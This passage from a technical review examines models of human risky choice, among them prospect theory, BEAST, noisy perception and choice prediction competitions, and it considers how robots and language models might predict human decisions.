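The maze choices are the paper's best evidence for the distinctive parts of prospect theory. A model in which people only dislike risk can't explain why 12 of the 17 players took the 5% chance of 25 points. However, if the population were evenly split, at least 12 of 17 players would still take the long shot about 7% of the time. The majority of 15 for the safe road is much harder to attribute to luck, because an even split would produce one that large only about 0.1% of the time.

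Each player also provided very little data for estimating their attitude to risk. One maze contains only a handful of risky forks, and the risk-aware model has six parameters for each player. Kwon and colleagues averaged many sampled values of these parameters. With so few choices, that average probably depends a lot on which values they allowed beforehand. The model might have predicted well because typical parameter values suit most people, even if the estimates captured little about each player. A comparison with a version that used the same parameters for everyone would have tested this.

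Kwon and colleagues warn of overfitting and note that both models learned from the same amount of data. This is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a model with more parameters usually needs more data. They also say that their main studies were limited to single decisions and that the maze only partly addresses this limitation.

### Distorted odds or too little planning?

In tasks with several steps, people may choose badly because they don't look far enough ahead. The previous maze experiment compared only two models, so it can't separate this from a distorted sense of probability. In a 2022 MIT doctoral thesis, *Study of Human Behavioral Models for Engineering Applications*, Yu tested noise, discounting (giving less weight to later costs) and the probability weighting of prospect theory together. For a significant majority of participants in a spatial planning task, the best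 explanation included discounting and, in particular, probability weighting.

A later paper by Kryven, Yu and colleagues, *Approximate planning in spatial search* (2024), puts more emphasis on limited planning. People searched mazes for a hidden exit in as few steps as possible and earned a bonus for good performance. Black tiles covered the rooms, and the exit was equally likely to be under any of them. From the right position, a player could see all the tiles in a room at once.

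The expected cost of searching a room is

C = s + pe + (1 − p)C′

where s is the number of steps to reach the room, p is the chance that the exit is there, e is the average number of further steps to the exit if it is, and C′ is the cost of the best plan if it isn't. Putting the negative of this cost into the usual exponential formula gives a noisy-rational model that plans perfectly. To represent short-sighted planning, the researchers multiplied the last term by a discount factor d between 0 and 1. To represent distorted probabilities, they replaced p and 1 − p with weighted versions.

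The two changes can have the same effect. For example, a small room two steps to the left might have a 25% chance of holding the exit, and a large room four steps to the right a 75% chance. The rooms are six steps apart, and finding the exit takes one more step inside either room. Searching the small room first takes 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.5 steps on average, and searching the large one first takes 6.5. With d = 0.6, the figures become 5.4 and 5.8, so the nearby small room looks better. Strong probability weighting also makes it look better, because the weights bring 25% and 75% closer together. A researcher who saw people choose the small room couldn't tell which process was responsible.

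Kryven and colleagues therefore included mazes where the processes lead to different predictions. One maze had two equally distant rooms with the same number of tiles, one long and the other compact. The perfect planner is indifferent between them, so the noisy-rational model predicts an even split for every β, whatever the probability weights. Discounting favours the compact room because the exit would be closer once the player saw it. In the two presentations of this maze, 71% and 68% of people searched the compact room first.

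The first experiment included 116 people and 40 mazes, most with only two rooms. The researchers split each person's choices into five parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other four. The model with discounting beat the noisy-rational model by 764 units of log-likelihood. With about 51.5 choices per person, it gave the average choice about 14% more probability. Predictions from a model combining discounting with imprecise counting of tiles had a correlation of 0.81 with the shares of people who made each initial choice, compared with 0.49 for the noisy-rational model.

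Some of that gap comes from the design. People in pilot studies had chosen nearby rooms more often than the perfect planner would, so the researchers designed the two-room mazes to bring out this difference. The noisy-rational model might do better in ordinary mazes. The first experiment also did not clearly distinguish planning from simple rules of thumb. The discounting model beat the best rule, which considered only the distance and size of the next room, by 47 units, or less than 1% more probability per choice.

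In the second experiment, 100 people navigated more complicated mazes with four to ten rooms. The probability-weighting model now led the best rule of thumb by 262 units and had the highest correlation with people's initial choices. Kryven and colleagues still considered the evidence for limited planning stronger, partly because people whose fitted discount factor implied more planning also took longer to make their first move. But they did not rule out probability weighting and noted that the two explanations overlap.

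Their average fitted weights also changed a lot between the experiments. A 10% chance received a weight of about 17% in the mostly two-room mazes and about 26% in the larger ones. Different people took part in each experiment, but the groups were large enough that the change probably reflects the mazes. A robot that learned the weights in a simple environment could therefore make poor predictions in a complicated one.

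### Robots with simulated partners

Several researchers have put prospect theory into models of interaction without testing them on human partners. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* uses a theoretical model in which people apply cumulative prospect theory and reason about what others will do. In that model, optimism and planning ahead both increase cooperation. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2021) combines the same two ideas in a framework that can also be used to infer rewards.

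Yu's thesis ends with a simulated rescue mission in a simplified two-dimensional city. More realistic assumptions about human behaviour reduced the cost of the mission by about 13%. This figure estimates what a better model could save if people behaved as the simulation assumes, and was not measured with human rescuers.

Kwon and colleagues fitted their model in advance, but a robot that meets a new partner doesn't know whether that person is cautious or bold. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, present a method that lets the robot reason about its partner's sensitivity to risk and adapt to it while they work together. In simulations, their robot coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner, improved the team's performance, and respected the partner's risk preferences more closely.

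Smith and Zhang suggest that the method will carry over to people. The simulations support the claim about adaptation, since the robot adapted to partners whose biases it did not know at the start. But the researchers chose how those partners would respond to risk. A human partner might misjudge the odds, fail to plan ahead or stop at yellow lights out of habit, and a robot that attributes this behavior to risk preferences could adapt incorrectly.

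## Predictive accuracy on large collections of gambles

Kwon and colleagues tested their models on a few decisions they designed themselves. Other researchers have compared choice models on hundreds or thousands of gambles, many generated at random, and scored the models on choices not used in fitting. Prospect theory does well on some collections but clearly worse than a rival on others. The strongest rivals don't evaluate each option separately.

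### Thirteen thousand gambles

The best-known collection is choices13k. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. The researchers drew the problems at random from a larger synthetic set and gave them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded anyone who picked the gamble on the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, reports 14,711 participants.

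In one problem, machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and −$1 otherwise, while machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. The expected rewards are $24.65 and $21.10. Participants were instructed to maximise the dollars they received, so choosing B was a mistake by the experiment's own standard. The stakes were small, because participants received a tenth of the result as a bonus. A negative result gave a bonus of zero, so no one could lose money, which makes the collection a poor test of loss aversion.

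Each problem has only about 19 judgments. If half of all people would choose A and each of 19 people chose once, the observed share would typically be off by 11 or 12 percentage points. Participants chose several times per problem, which reduces the error somewhat, but even a perfect model would not match the observed shares exactly. The collection is valuable because it has thousands of problems, and these errors average out when researchers compare two models across that many problems.

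In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used this kind of data to search for better theories. A traditional theory fixes the shape of its value function in advance, for example as a power of the reward. Peterson's team instead built theories out of neural networks that learned such shapes from the data but still had to take the form of a psychological theory. They rediscovered ideas psychologists already had and also found a more accurate model.

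Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, cite this work as evidence that useful predictions depend on context, meaning that an option's attractiveness depends on the alternative. The noisy-rational and risk-aware models rule this out because they compute each option's score only from its own outcomes. Researchers can test this assumption with pairs of options. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B and 70% choose B over C. The odds are 2.33 to 1 in each pair, so with a single β the odds of A over C must be 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.4 to 1, which means about 84% of people should choose A. If only 60% do, no set of separate scores can reproduce all three results under the exponential formula, however the modeller transforms rewards and probabilities.

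*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) also found that comparison matters in choices13k. It used *symbolic regression*, which tries many formulas and keeps those that fit well for their length. The search rediscovered expected utility theory and, among longer formulas, prospect theory. The best formula was longer still. It transforms rewards and probabilities as prospect theory does, but then compares the options and counts the advantages of each, replacing negative values with zero. So the transformations in prospect theory may be useful even if its assumption that people score each option separately is wrong.

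### Competitions on unseen gambles

Ido Erev and colleagues ran choice prediction competitions for other researchers in 2015 and 2018. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the 2018 competition, called CPC18.

In each problem, participants chose between two options 25 times. They received no feedback for the first five choices, and after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. Some options had as many as ten possible outcomes, and some descriptions left out the probabilities. The 926 participants each faced 30 of the 270 problems, making 694,500 choices in total. The problems included demonstrations of 14 classic anomalies, such as the Allais paradox, in which people's attitudes to risk change when one option becomes certain.

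Competitors could train their models on 210 problems. They had to submit working code before the organisers published the remaining 60, then use it to predict the share of people choosing each option in each block of five trials. This test is stricter than most published comparisons because nobody could adjust a model after seeing the test problems.

The organisers scored the models by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and observed shares. They also converted this into an equivalent number of observations, the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model does. If half of a population takes an option, the average of n people making one choice each has an expected squared error of 0.25/n. A model that misses by 10 percentage points has a squared error of 0.01, so it is as accurate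 as the average of 25 people. The same error corresponds to fewer people in the competition, partly because each person's score was an average of five choices and so varied less.

Twenty teams submitted models in time. The winner, worth 23.7 observations, combined psychological theory with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The best model without machine learning was worth 22.7, which was not statistically significantly different from the winner. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th and was worth 15.2. With 60 test problems, the ranking was not very precise, and 14 entries did not do significantly worse than the winner.

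*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) summarises the result as relatively generic machine-learning models outperforming psychological theories. The winning algorithm was generic, but its inputs included the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST. The correlation between the winner's predictions and BEAST's was 0.963, so machine learning mostly made small corrections to a theory that already predicted well.

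### Noise helps prospect theory more than machine learning does

After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on problems with known probabilities, using only the choices people made before receiving feedback. Prospect theory was designed for these conditions. The researchers fitted the older theories to 182 problems and tested them on 48 others. They also used each theory's predictions as input to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

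| Theory | Squared error alone | Typical miss, in percentage points | Squared error with a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 10 | 0.0092 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 14 | 0.0190 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 37 | 0.0232 |

BEAST had about half the squared error of noisy prospect theory, so its typical error (the square root of the squared error) was about 30% smaller. Some of this advantage may come from fitting its parameters to a larger dataset, which also included choices after feedback and problems with unknown probabilities.

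Adding noise to prospect theory reduced its squared error by a factor of seven. Without noise, the theory can predict only that everyone will choose the same option, which is far off when people split 60 to 40. Accurate prediction therefore requires something like the noise in the noisy-rational model.

A noisy-rational model cannot predict that more than half of people will choose the worse of two options, which adds to its squared error when most people do. In the online cup-stacking study, 84% of participants chose the worse tower, so the model's squared error is at least 0.34², or 0.116. If one problem in ten were like this, the model's average error would be at least 0.0116, higher than BEAST's, even if it predicted the other nine perfectly.

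All seven competition entries that combined theory with machine learning used BEAST or a close variant. This is weaker evidence for BEAST than it may seem, because the organisers had published code that used it as a baseline, and anyone could build on that code. The comparison with other theories is more informative, but several of the people who ran it had also helped to develop BEAST.

### How BEAST produces errors

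BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". It assumes that people respond to expected reward but also imagine a few possible outcomes and are swayed by what they happen to imagine. With EV for expected reward and ST for the average of the imagined outcomes, a person chooses A over B if

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

where e is normally distributed noise with a mean of zero. The noise disappears when one option is at least as good as the other at every level of luck and sometimes better.

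The person imagines outcomes using four "tools". With the unbiased tool, they draw outcomes according to the stated probabilities. With the uniform tool, they treat every listed outcome as equally likely. With the pessimistic tool, which applies only when the options meet certain conditions, they pick the worst outcome. With the sign tool, they consider only whether an outcome is a gain, a loss or zero. Agassi and Plonsky explain the biased tools as habits from other situations. For example, assuming the worst works well against an opponent who can influence the result, and ignoring stated probabilities works well when they are unreliable.

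Two familiar choices show how this model leads to systematic errors. In these examples, which use invented settings, each person imagines five outcomes, using the unbiased tool half the time and the uniform and pessimistic tools a quarter of the time each. For simplicity, the examples leave out the sign tool and the noise.

For the choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, the gamble pays either $30 more or $100 less than the sure money in each imagined outcome. The chance that it pays more is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.525, since it never does under the pessimistic tool. The gamble's expected reward is $4 higher, so a person chooses it only if it pays more in at least four of the five imagined outcomes. The model therefore predicts that 22% of people choose the gamble and 78% take the sure money.

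The same settings make the long shot from the maze game, a 5% chance of 25 points instead of a sure 2, more popular. Someone who imagines five outcomes will choose it if even one is a win, and the uniform tool produces a win half the time.

| Worse option | Share choosing it, all draws unbiased | Share choosing it, half of draws biased |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $100 instead of an 80% chance of $130 | 26% | 78% |
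| 5% chance of 25 points instead of a sure 2 | 23% | 56% |

BEAST therefore produces majorities for the worse option in both directions without curving the rewards or applying a weighting function to the probabilities. The risk-aware model needed very different values of β to produce clear majorities in these two choices. The settings used here show only that BEAST can produce both majorities, and they don't work equally well for all choices. If the first choice becomes a sure loss of $100 or an 80% chance of losing $130, BEAST with these settings predicts that only 31% of people take the gamble. Most people gamble in such cases, which BEAST explains with the sign tool, which makes any chance of avoiding a loss attractive.

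In BEAST, choices also depend on context, because the person imagines the outcomes of both options together, with good luck for one accompanying good luck for the other. In the choices13k problem above, a person who imagines bad luck compares losing $1 on machine A with winning $21 on machine B. The $22 difference is the regret they would expect from choosing A. If machine B could also lose money, the same $1 loss on A would deter people much less.

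### Random gambles and hand-picked ones

In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models on 19 datasets and found that a version of cumulative prospect theory predicted best. They had excluded BEAST because it requires simulation and is difficult to fit. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST included, along with AdaBEAST, a more flexible version that can use each sampling tool at a different rate and has no separate term for expected reward. They dropped four datasets, three because of mismatched records and one because the same problems appeared in both the training and test data, which left 1,565 problems in 15 datasets.

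Prospect theory again did best when the models were fitted to some of people's choices and tested on other choices by the same people. AdaBEAST came fifth on problems with both gains and losses and tenth on problems with only gains. The original BEAST did poorly on the gains-only problems, mainly because of studies that used gambles designed to shift people's choices in particular ways. AdaBEAST beat all 58 other models on the only two of the 15 sets that consisted entirely of randomly selected gambles.

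The ranking also changed when the models had to predict the choices of people they had no data on. On problems with gains and losses, BEAST and AdaBEAST were then both among the top three and did not differ significantly from prospect theory. On problems with only gains, a theory based on how strongly an outcome stands out predicted best, and AdaBEAST was not significantly worse.

Agassi and Plonsky conclude that accurate prediction doesn't require transforming rewards and probabilities. AdaBEAST's results support this, but Agassi and Plonsky's explanation of when each model predicts better is more tentative because it relies heavily on two datasets. A robot would usually have to predict a stranger's choice in a decision that no experimenter designed, which is harder. Prospect theory's greater accuracy for familiar people therefore matters less for robots.

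Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) published a later version of the competition paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, where they call the winning combination BEAST-GB. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices better than dozens of behavioural models and better than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also transferred to experimental settings it had not been trained on. This transfer is the best argument for keeping a theory in the model even when data are plentiful, because a theory can still be useful in settings the data don't cover.

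### How much is there left to predict?

An error of 10 points could mean that a theory is poor or that people are unpredictable. Completeness is a measure that separates the two. Fudenberg and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), a working paper that they published in 2022. It compares the theory with a naive prediction and with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

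completeness = (E_naive − E_theory) / (E_naive − E_best)

Here E is the prediction error. A theory with an error of 70 is 75% complete if the naive error is 100 and the lowest possible error is 60. Nobody knows the lowest possible error exactly, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimated it with machine learning.

On this measure, cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete in predicting the sure amounts that people consider as good as a lottery. Its mean squared error was still 67.38, a typical miss of about 8 units, but most of that error was variation that no model could have predicted from the same features of the lotteries. The best model tested of how people perceive randomness was only 24% complete.

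This is compatible with BEAST having half the error of prospect theory. The tasks differ, since people priced a lottery in one and chose between two options in the other. A large relative difference in error can also correspond to a small difference in completeness. Suppose the naive squared error in the competition were 0.10 and BEAST were the best possible predictor. Noisy prospect theory would then be (0.10 − 0.0198) / (0.10 − 0.0100), or 89% complete, despite having twice BEAST's error.

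When most people choose the worse of two options, the noisy-rational model's completeness is zero or less, because the model can do no better than the naive prediction of an even split.

The 95% figure also assumes the best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, which scores a theory together with a probability distribution over its parameters. A theory scores lower if many of the parameter values it allows predict badly. This is closer to the situation of a robot with a new partner, whose parameters it doesn't yet know.

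### Repeated choices

CPC18 also shows how people choose when they face the same problem again and again. Ma, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *OptScientist*, used the data to test an automated system that searches for short formulas describing what people seem to maximise. It converts scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, so any improvement over the noisy-rational model comes from a better score. The system arrived at

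score of an option = immediate value − cost of switching + effect of forgone reward

The switching penalty applies if the person chose the other option last time. The last term is supposed to shift predicted choices towards the option the person now wishes they had taken.

The fitted formula predicted 82.9% of held-out choices with only five distinct numerical constants. A neural network reached about 84%. Because the strongest models all scored between 82% and 84%, Ma and colleagues suggest that there is little left to predict. That is plausible for models that use the same variables, but adding a new variable could still improve accuracy.

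The test was also easier than the competition. Ma and colleagues split the choices at random, and the test set included about 74 of the 750 choices made by each of 686 people. The system had therefore been trained on many other choices by the same people, probably including choices on the same gambles. It was also given each person's previous choice, which is very informative. In the fitted formula, having just chosen option B raises B's score by 1.65, while an increase of one standard deviation in B's expected reward raises it by only 0.57.

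Ma and colleagues interpret this as a result of the mental effort of switching. But a person who prefers B will also keep choosing it, and the formula can represent that preference only through the previous choice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the previous choice independently of preference, for example by assigning the first choice at random.

The evidence on forgone outcomes is weaker. A change of one standard deviation in the forgone payoff moves the score by only 0.07. The printed equation also lowers the score of B when the forgone payoff is high, whichever option the person passed up. This matches the verbal description only when the person chose B. Under the equation, someone who chose A and then saw B pay well would become slightly less likely to choose B.

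Predicting which option is more likely to be chosen is also easier than predicting how likely it is. The five-constant formula's predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 17 percentage points on average. A seven-constant version predicted fewer choices correctly (79.8%) but reduced that error to 12 points. A driver deciding whether to pull out in front of another car would probably be better off with the seven-constant version, because the decision depends on how small the risk is.

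### Language models as predictors

Centaur predicts human choices with a large language model instead of a five-constant formula. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Centaur* as a foundation model of human cognition, meaning one general model for many kinds of psychological experiment. According to heise online's report *Study: AI model "Centaur" predicts human behavior*, they took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million human decisions. The final paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its supplement describes models for particular kinds of task, including a prospect theory model.

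Critics mainly object to the claim about cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people decide. It also points out that such a system could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related objection that matching human answers doesn't establish that a system thinks as people do, because two systems can produce the same answers by entirely different processes.

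This objection may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, at least while new decisions resemble the ones in the training data, but it has practical consequences when they don't. If BEAST predicts badly in a new setting, a researcher can check whether people there are more pessimistic or imagine more outcomes. With a network of 70 billion parameters, there is no similarly obvious thing to check.

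Language models without this extra training can overestimate how rational people are, which is also the main error of the noisy-rational model. Liu and colleagues found this bias in 2024 in the language models of that time.

SimBench, a newer test, includes 14,568 questions from choices13k. The prompts describe the language model as a Mechanical Turk worker in the United States, give it the original instruction to maximise dollars, and ask which machine it would choose. A model that follows the instruction literally will pick the machine with the higher expected reward, but many real workers given the same instruction did not. To score well, the model must therefore predict how people respond to the instruction rather than follow it.

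Another possibility is to train a language model to explain the choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) did this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and listed the psychological mechanisms in its written reasoning, including risk seeking, uncertainty aversion, overweighting of large gains, underweighting of small probabilities, anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. With so many mechanisms, some of which have opposite effects, the model can explain almost any choice after the fact. The explanations are useful only if the model can also predict which mechanism will apply to a new gamble.

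## Noise before valuation as a rival explanation of risk aversion

The noisy-rational model assumes that people know what each option is worth but make random errors when choosing. Other models put the noise earlier, in how people perceive the amounts on offer. In such a model, someone who cares only about expected reward can still take the sure $100 most of the time. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) derives a simple rule for when this happens.

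### How an imprecise sense of number produces caution

When people judge at a glance how many dots are on a screen, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of dots, so they can tell 10 from 15 about as reliably as 100 from 150. Psychologists often model this by placing numbers on a logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere. Khaw and colleagues assume that people use the same rough sense of size when they judge a gamble intuitively. They don't expect anyone to confuse a guaranteed $20 with a guaranteed $22, because people can compare those numbers exactly.

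Suppose a person can have a sure amount C or a prize X that pays with probability p. The person's impressions of the two amounts are

r_X = log X + noise

r_C = log C + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation ν. The person also expects the amounts in choices like this one to vary, with a standard deviation of σ on the logarithmic scale.

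An impression of an unusually large amount is probably too high, so the person does best to shrink it towards what is typical. Bayes' rule gives the right amount of shrinkage. The best estimate of the prize is exp(α + k·r_X), where α is a constant and

k = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

The factor k is 1 when there is no noise and falls towards 0 as the noise grows. The sure amount gets the same treatment, with the same α. A person who wants the highest expected reward takes the gamble if p times the estimated prize exceeds the estimated sure amount. After taking logarithms, that condition is

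log p + k·r_X > k·r_C

The impressions are correct on average, so the person takes the gamble more than half the time only if

k·log(X/C) > log(1/p)

When k = 1, the condition is that pX must exceed C, which is the ordinary comparison of expected rewards. The prize has to be larger if k is below 1.

The threshold for k is log(1.25)/log(1.3), or about 0.85, when the choice is between an 80% chance of $130 and a sure $100. At k = 0.75, the $130 seems only about 22% larger than the $100. It would have to seem at least 25% larger to make up for the 20% chance of nothing, so the person usually takes the sure money. The threshold is about 0.97 in the cup-stacking task, where the choice is between a 20% chance of 105 points and a sure 20, so even slight shrinkage favours the stable tower.

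These are the same thresholds as for the reward exponent in expected utility theory, because the rule amounts to comparing pX^k with C^k. The two explanations therefore predict the same majorities, but they differ in what happens when the noise changes. The full probability of taking the gamble is

P(gamble) = Φ((log(X/C) − log(1/p)/k) / (√2·ν))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.35, a value that Khaw and colleagues use as an illustration, the formula gives these predictions for the $130 gamble:

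| Noise ν | Shrinkage factor k | Share taking the sure $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.96 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 55% |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 81% |

More noise before valuation pushes people towards the sure option, whereas more noise in the noisy-rational model pushes every choice towards an even split. Someone who can't tell large sums from small ones should take the option that is certain to pay.

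A single level of noise still doesn't fit every choice. With σ = 0.35, a ν of about 0.13 reproduces the 84% who chose the stable tower, but it predicts that only 49% will take the sure $100. The fit could improve if people have different expectations about points and dollars, but then the modeller has to find out what those expectations are.

### Losses and long shots

The same rule predicts risk seeking for losses. A person who shrinks both amounts underestimates how much worse a $130 loss is than a $100 loss. When k is below 0.85, most people therefore accept an 80% chance of losing $130 to avoid a sure loss of $100. Unlike prospect theory, this explanation requires no special attitude to losses.

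Noise in the amounts can't explain the maze players who preferred a 5% chance of 25 points to a sure 2. That would require k to exceed 1.19, and k is never above 1. Khaw and colleagues deal with long shots by assuming that people also perceive probabilities imprecisely and shrink the odds towards typical ones. When the noise is small, this produces a weighting function like those in prospect theory:

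w(p) = αp^c / (αp^c + (1 − p)^c)

where α is now a different constant and c lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and c = 0.6, a 5% chance has a weight of about 15% and an 80% chance about 70%. If k = 0.9, the model then predicts a majority for the long shot and a majority for the sure $100. But, like the 1992 prospect-theory parameters, it overweights the unstable tower's 20% chance (here to 30%) and so wrongly makes that tower the more popular choice.

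### The Columbia experiment

Khaw and colleagues had 20 Columbia University students each make several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a prize. The sure amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was one to four times as large. They chose awkward numbers so that students would judge the amounts instead of doing arithmetic. They repeated each choice several times, in random order, to see how consistently each student answered.

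According to the model, only the ratio of the prize to the sure amount matters, so doubling both should not affect choices. A softmax with a fixed β predicts instead that choices become less random as the stakes rise. The students based their choices almost entirely on the ratio, although they responded somewhat less to the prize when the sure amount was $31.40.

The researchers then compared their model with a softmax over expected utility, in which a power function curves the rewards. Both models have two parameters. The researchers fitted them to three-quarters of the choices and tested them on the rest:

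| Parameters | Log-likelihood, noisy perception | Log-likelihood, softmax over expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all students | −940.0 | −993.5 |
| Separate for each student | −677.5 | −688.0 |

The reported statistics imply that each test used about 2,100 choices. The noisy-perception model therefore gave the average choice about 2.6% more probability when all students shared parameters, and only about 0.5% more when each student had their own. Khaw and colleagues report odds of more than 10²⁶ to 1 in favour of their model even in the second case. Those odds count the fitted choices as well as the test choices, and they are a poor guide to how much better the model would predict any one decision.

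The model's most distinctive prediction is that people whose choices are noisier are also more risk-averse, because ν controls both. A softmax over expected utility does not predict this link, because the noise and the curvature of the utility function are separate parameters. Among the 19 students whose choices depended mainly on the ratio, those who responded less to it were generally more risk-averse, as predicted. Khaw and colleagues also cite a 2018 replication by Garcia and colleagues, in which people who were worse at comparing numbers of dots made noisier and more cautious choices between gambles. This is better evidence for the proposed cause, because the dot task involves neither money nor risk.

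Experiments that distract people while they choose have given mixed evidence. Several found that people took fewer risks while holding a list of numbers or letters in memory. Olschewski and colleagues found in 2018 that distraction made choices more random but barely changed risk aversion. Khaw and colleagues object that this study measured risk aversion with a model that adds noise after valuation, which fitted their own data poorly.

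The ratio rule may also fail at higher stakes. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more risk-averse when real payoffs rose to hundreds of dollars. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) attributes such changes to the same kind of noise. On this account, stakes should matter more when people put a dollar value on a lottery than when they choose between two options.

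### Boxes without risk

If people misjudge gambles because gambles are hard to value, they should also misjudge riskless options that are equally hard to value. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with imaginary boxes of money. One set had 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box drawn at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at a different amount is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

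The main experiment had 184 online participants, who each valued 12 lotteries and the 12 corresponding mirrors. For most of these valuations, participants chose between the boxes and each simple sum on a rising list, and the point where they switched gave their valuation. They overvalued gains when few boxes contained money and undervalued them when many did, and the pattern reversed for losses.

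Prospect theory attributes this pattern to probability weighting, but it was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly for lotteries also tended to show them more strongly for mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. In another version, with 113 university students and five times the incentives, the two percentages fell to 82% and 54%.

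Oprea concludes that many apparent risk preferences are mistakes caused by complexity, though he doesn't deny that risk preferences exist. He lists noisy perception, inattention and other shortcuts as possible sources of the mistakes. The experiment wasn't designed to tell these apart.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that confusing instructions caused measurement error, which produced the pattern. Wu (2025) summarises the argument in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, and Simonsohn gives more detail on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25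 above 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

Random answers can produce the pattern because they average near the middle of the scale. Suppose 70% of people value each mirror correctly and 30% pick a random number between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The mean valuation of the $2.50 mirror is then $5.50, and that of the $22.50 mirror is $19.50. A researcher who took these for valuations of lotteries would conclude that people treat a 10% chance as 22% and a 90% chance as 78%.

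In his initial reply, Oprea points out that the pattern remains in the mean valuations of participants who made no comprehension errors. He argues that the median hides a clear skew towards the errors that prospect theory predicts, and that his critics overestimate how confused participants were. But random answers would also produce a skew. On a scale from $0 to $25, there is much more room to overvalue a $2.50 mirror than to undervalue it. Data Colada also reports that 12.4% of the participants with no comprehension errors still gave incoherent valuations.

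The critics' subsample isn't decisive either. Excluding everyone who made an error probably removes many of the people who find valuation hardest, and complexity should affect those people most.

Choices between two options are a better test, because random answers can't create a majority for the worse one. The results so far conflict. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently, but Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated the two almost identically. Oprea's experiment is therefore good evidence that prospect-theory patterns can appear in price lists without any risk, but weak evidence about why most people take the sure $100.

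### Random errors that look like risk preferences

Random errors can also create false differences between people. Earlier studies had found that people who did worse on cognitive tests were more risk-averse. Ola Andersson and colleagues argued in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* (2016) that this link may be spurious.

Suppose someone faces a list of ten choices and truly prefers the safe option in three of them. If they make a fifth of the choices at random, the expected number of safe choices is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4, so they look more cautious than they are. With a different list, the same person might truly prefer the safe option in seven choices. Choosing at random a fifth of the time then lowers the expected number to 6.6, so they look less cautious than they are.

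Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of the Danish population choice lists that biased measured risk aversion upward or downward. Cognitive ability correlated negatively or positively with measured risk aversion, depending on the list. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to how randomly people chose, not to their risk preferences.

The link between noise and caution at Columbia is less likely to be spurious in this way, because the researchers estimated how each student's choices changed with the size of the prize. Random slips pull very high and very low choice shares towards a half but don't move the point of indifference. They could still shift the fitted estimate somewhat, since the students saw a limited range of prizes.

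### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

Economists often estimate risk aversion with a softmax over expected utility. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester (2018) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this can go badly wrong, because the predicted chance of taking the riskier option can fall and then rise again as risk aversion increases.

In the running example, suppose the person values an amount x at x^a, so a lower exponent means more risk aversion, and β = 1. At a = 0.65, the sure $100 is worth about 1.02 more than the gamble, and the model predicts that 26% of people will gamble. At a = 0.1, all positive amounts have similar values, and the difference shrinks to 0.28. The noise stays the same, so the predicted share who gamble rises to 43%.

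Economists often divide x^a by a, which removes the reversal for this gamble, but the reversal can return when every outcome is positive. For a choice between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or $1, with β = 5, the predicted share of people who gamble falls to 18% at a = −1, then rises to 35% at a = −4 and 43% at a = −9.

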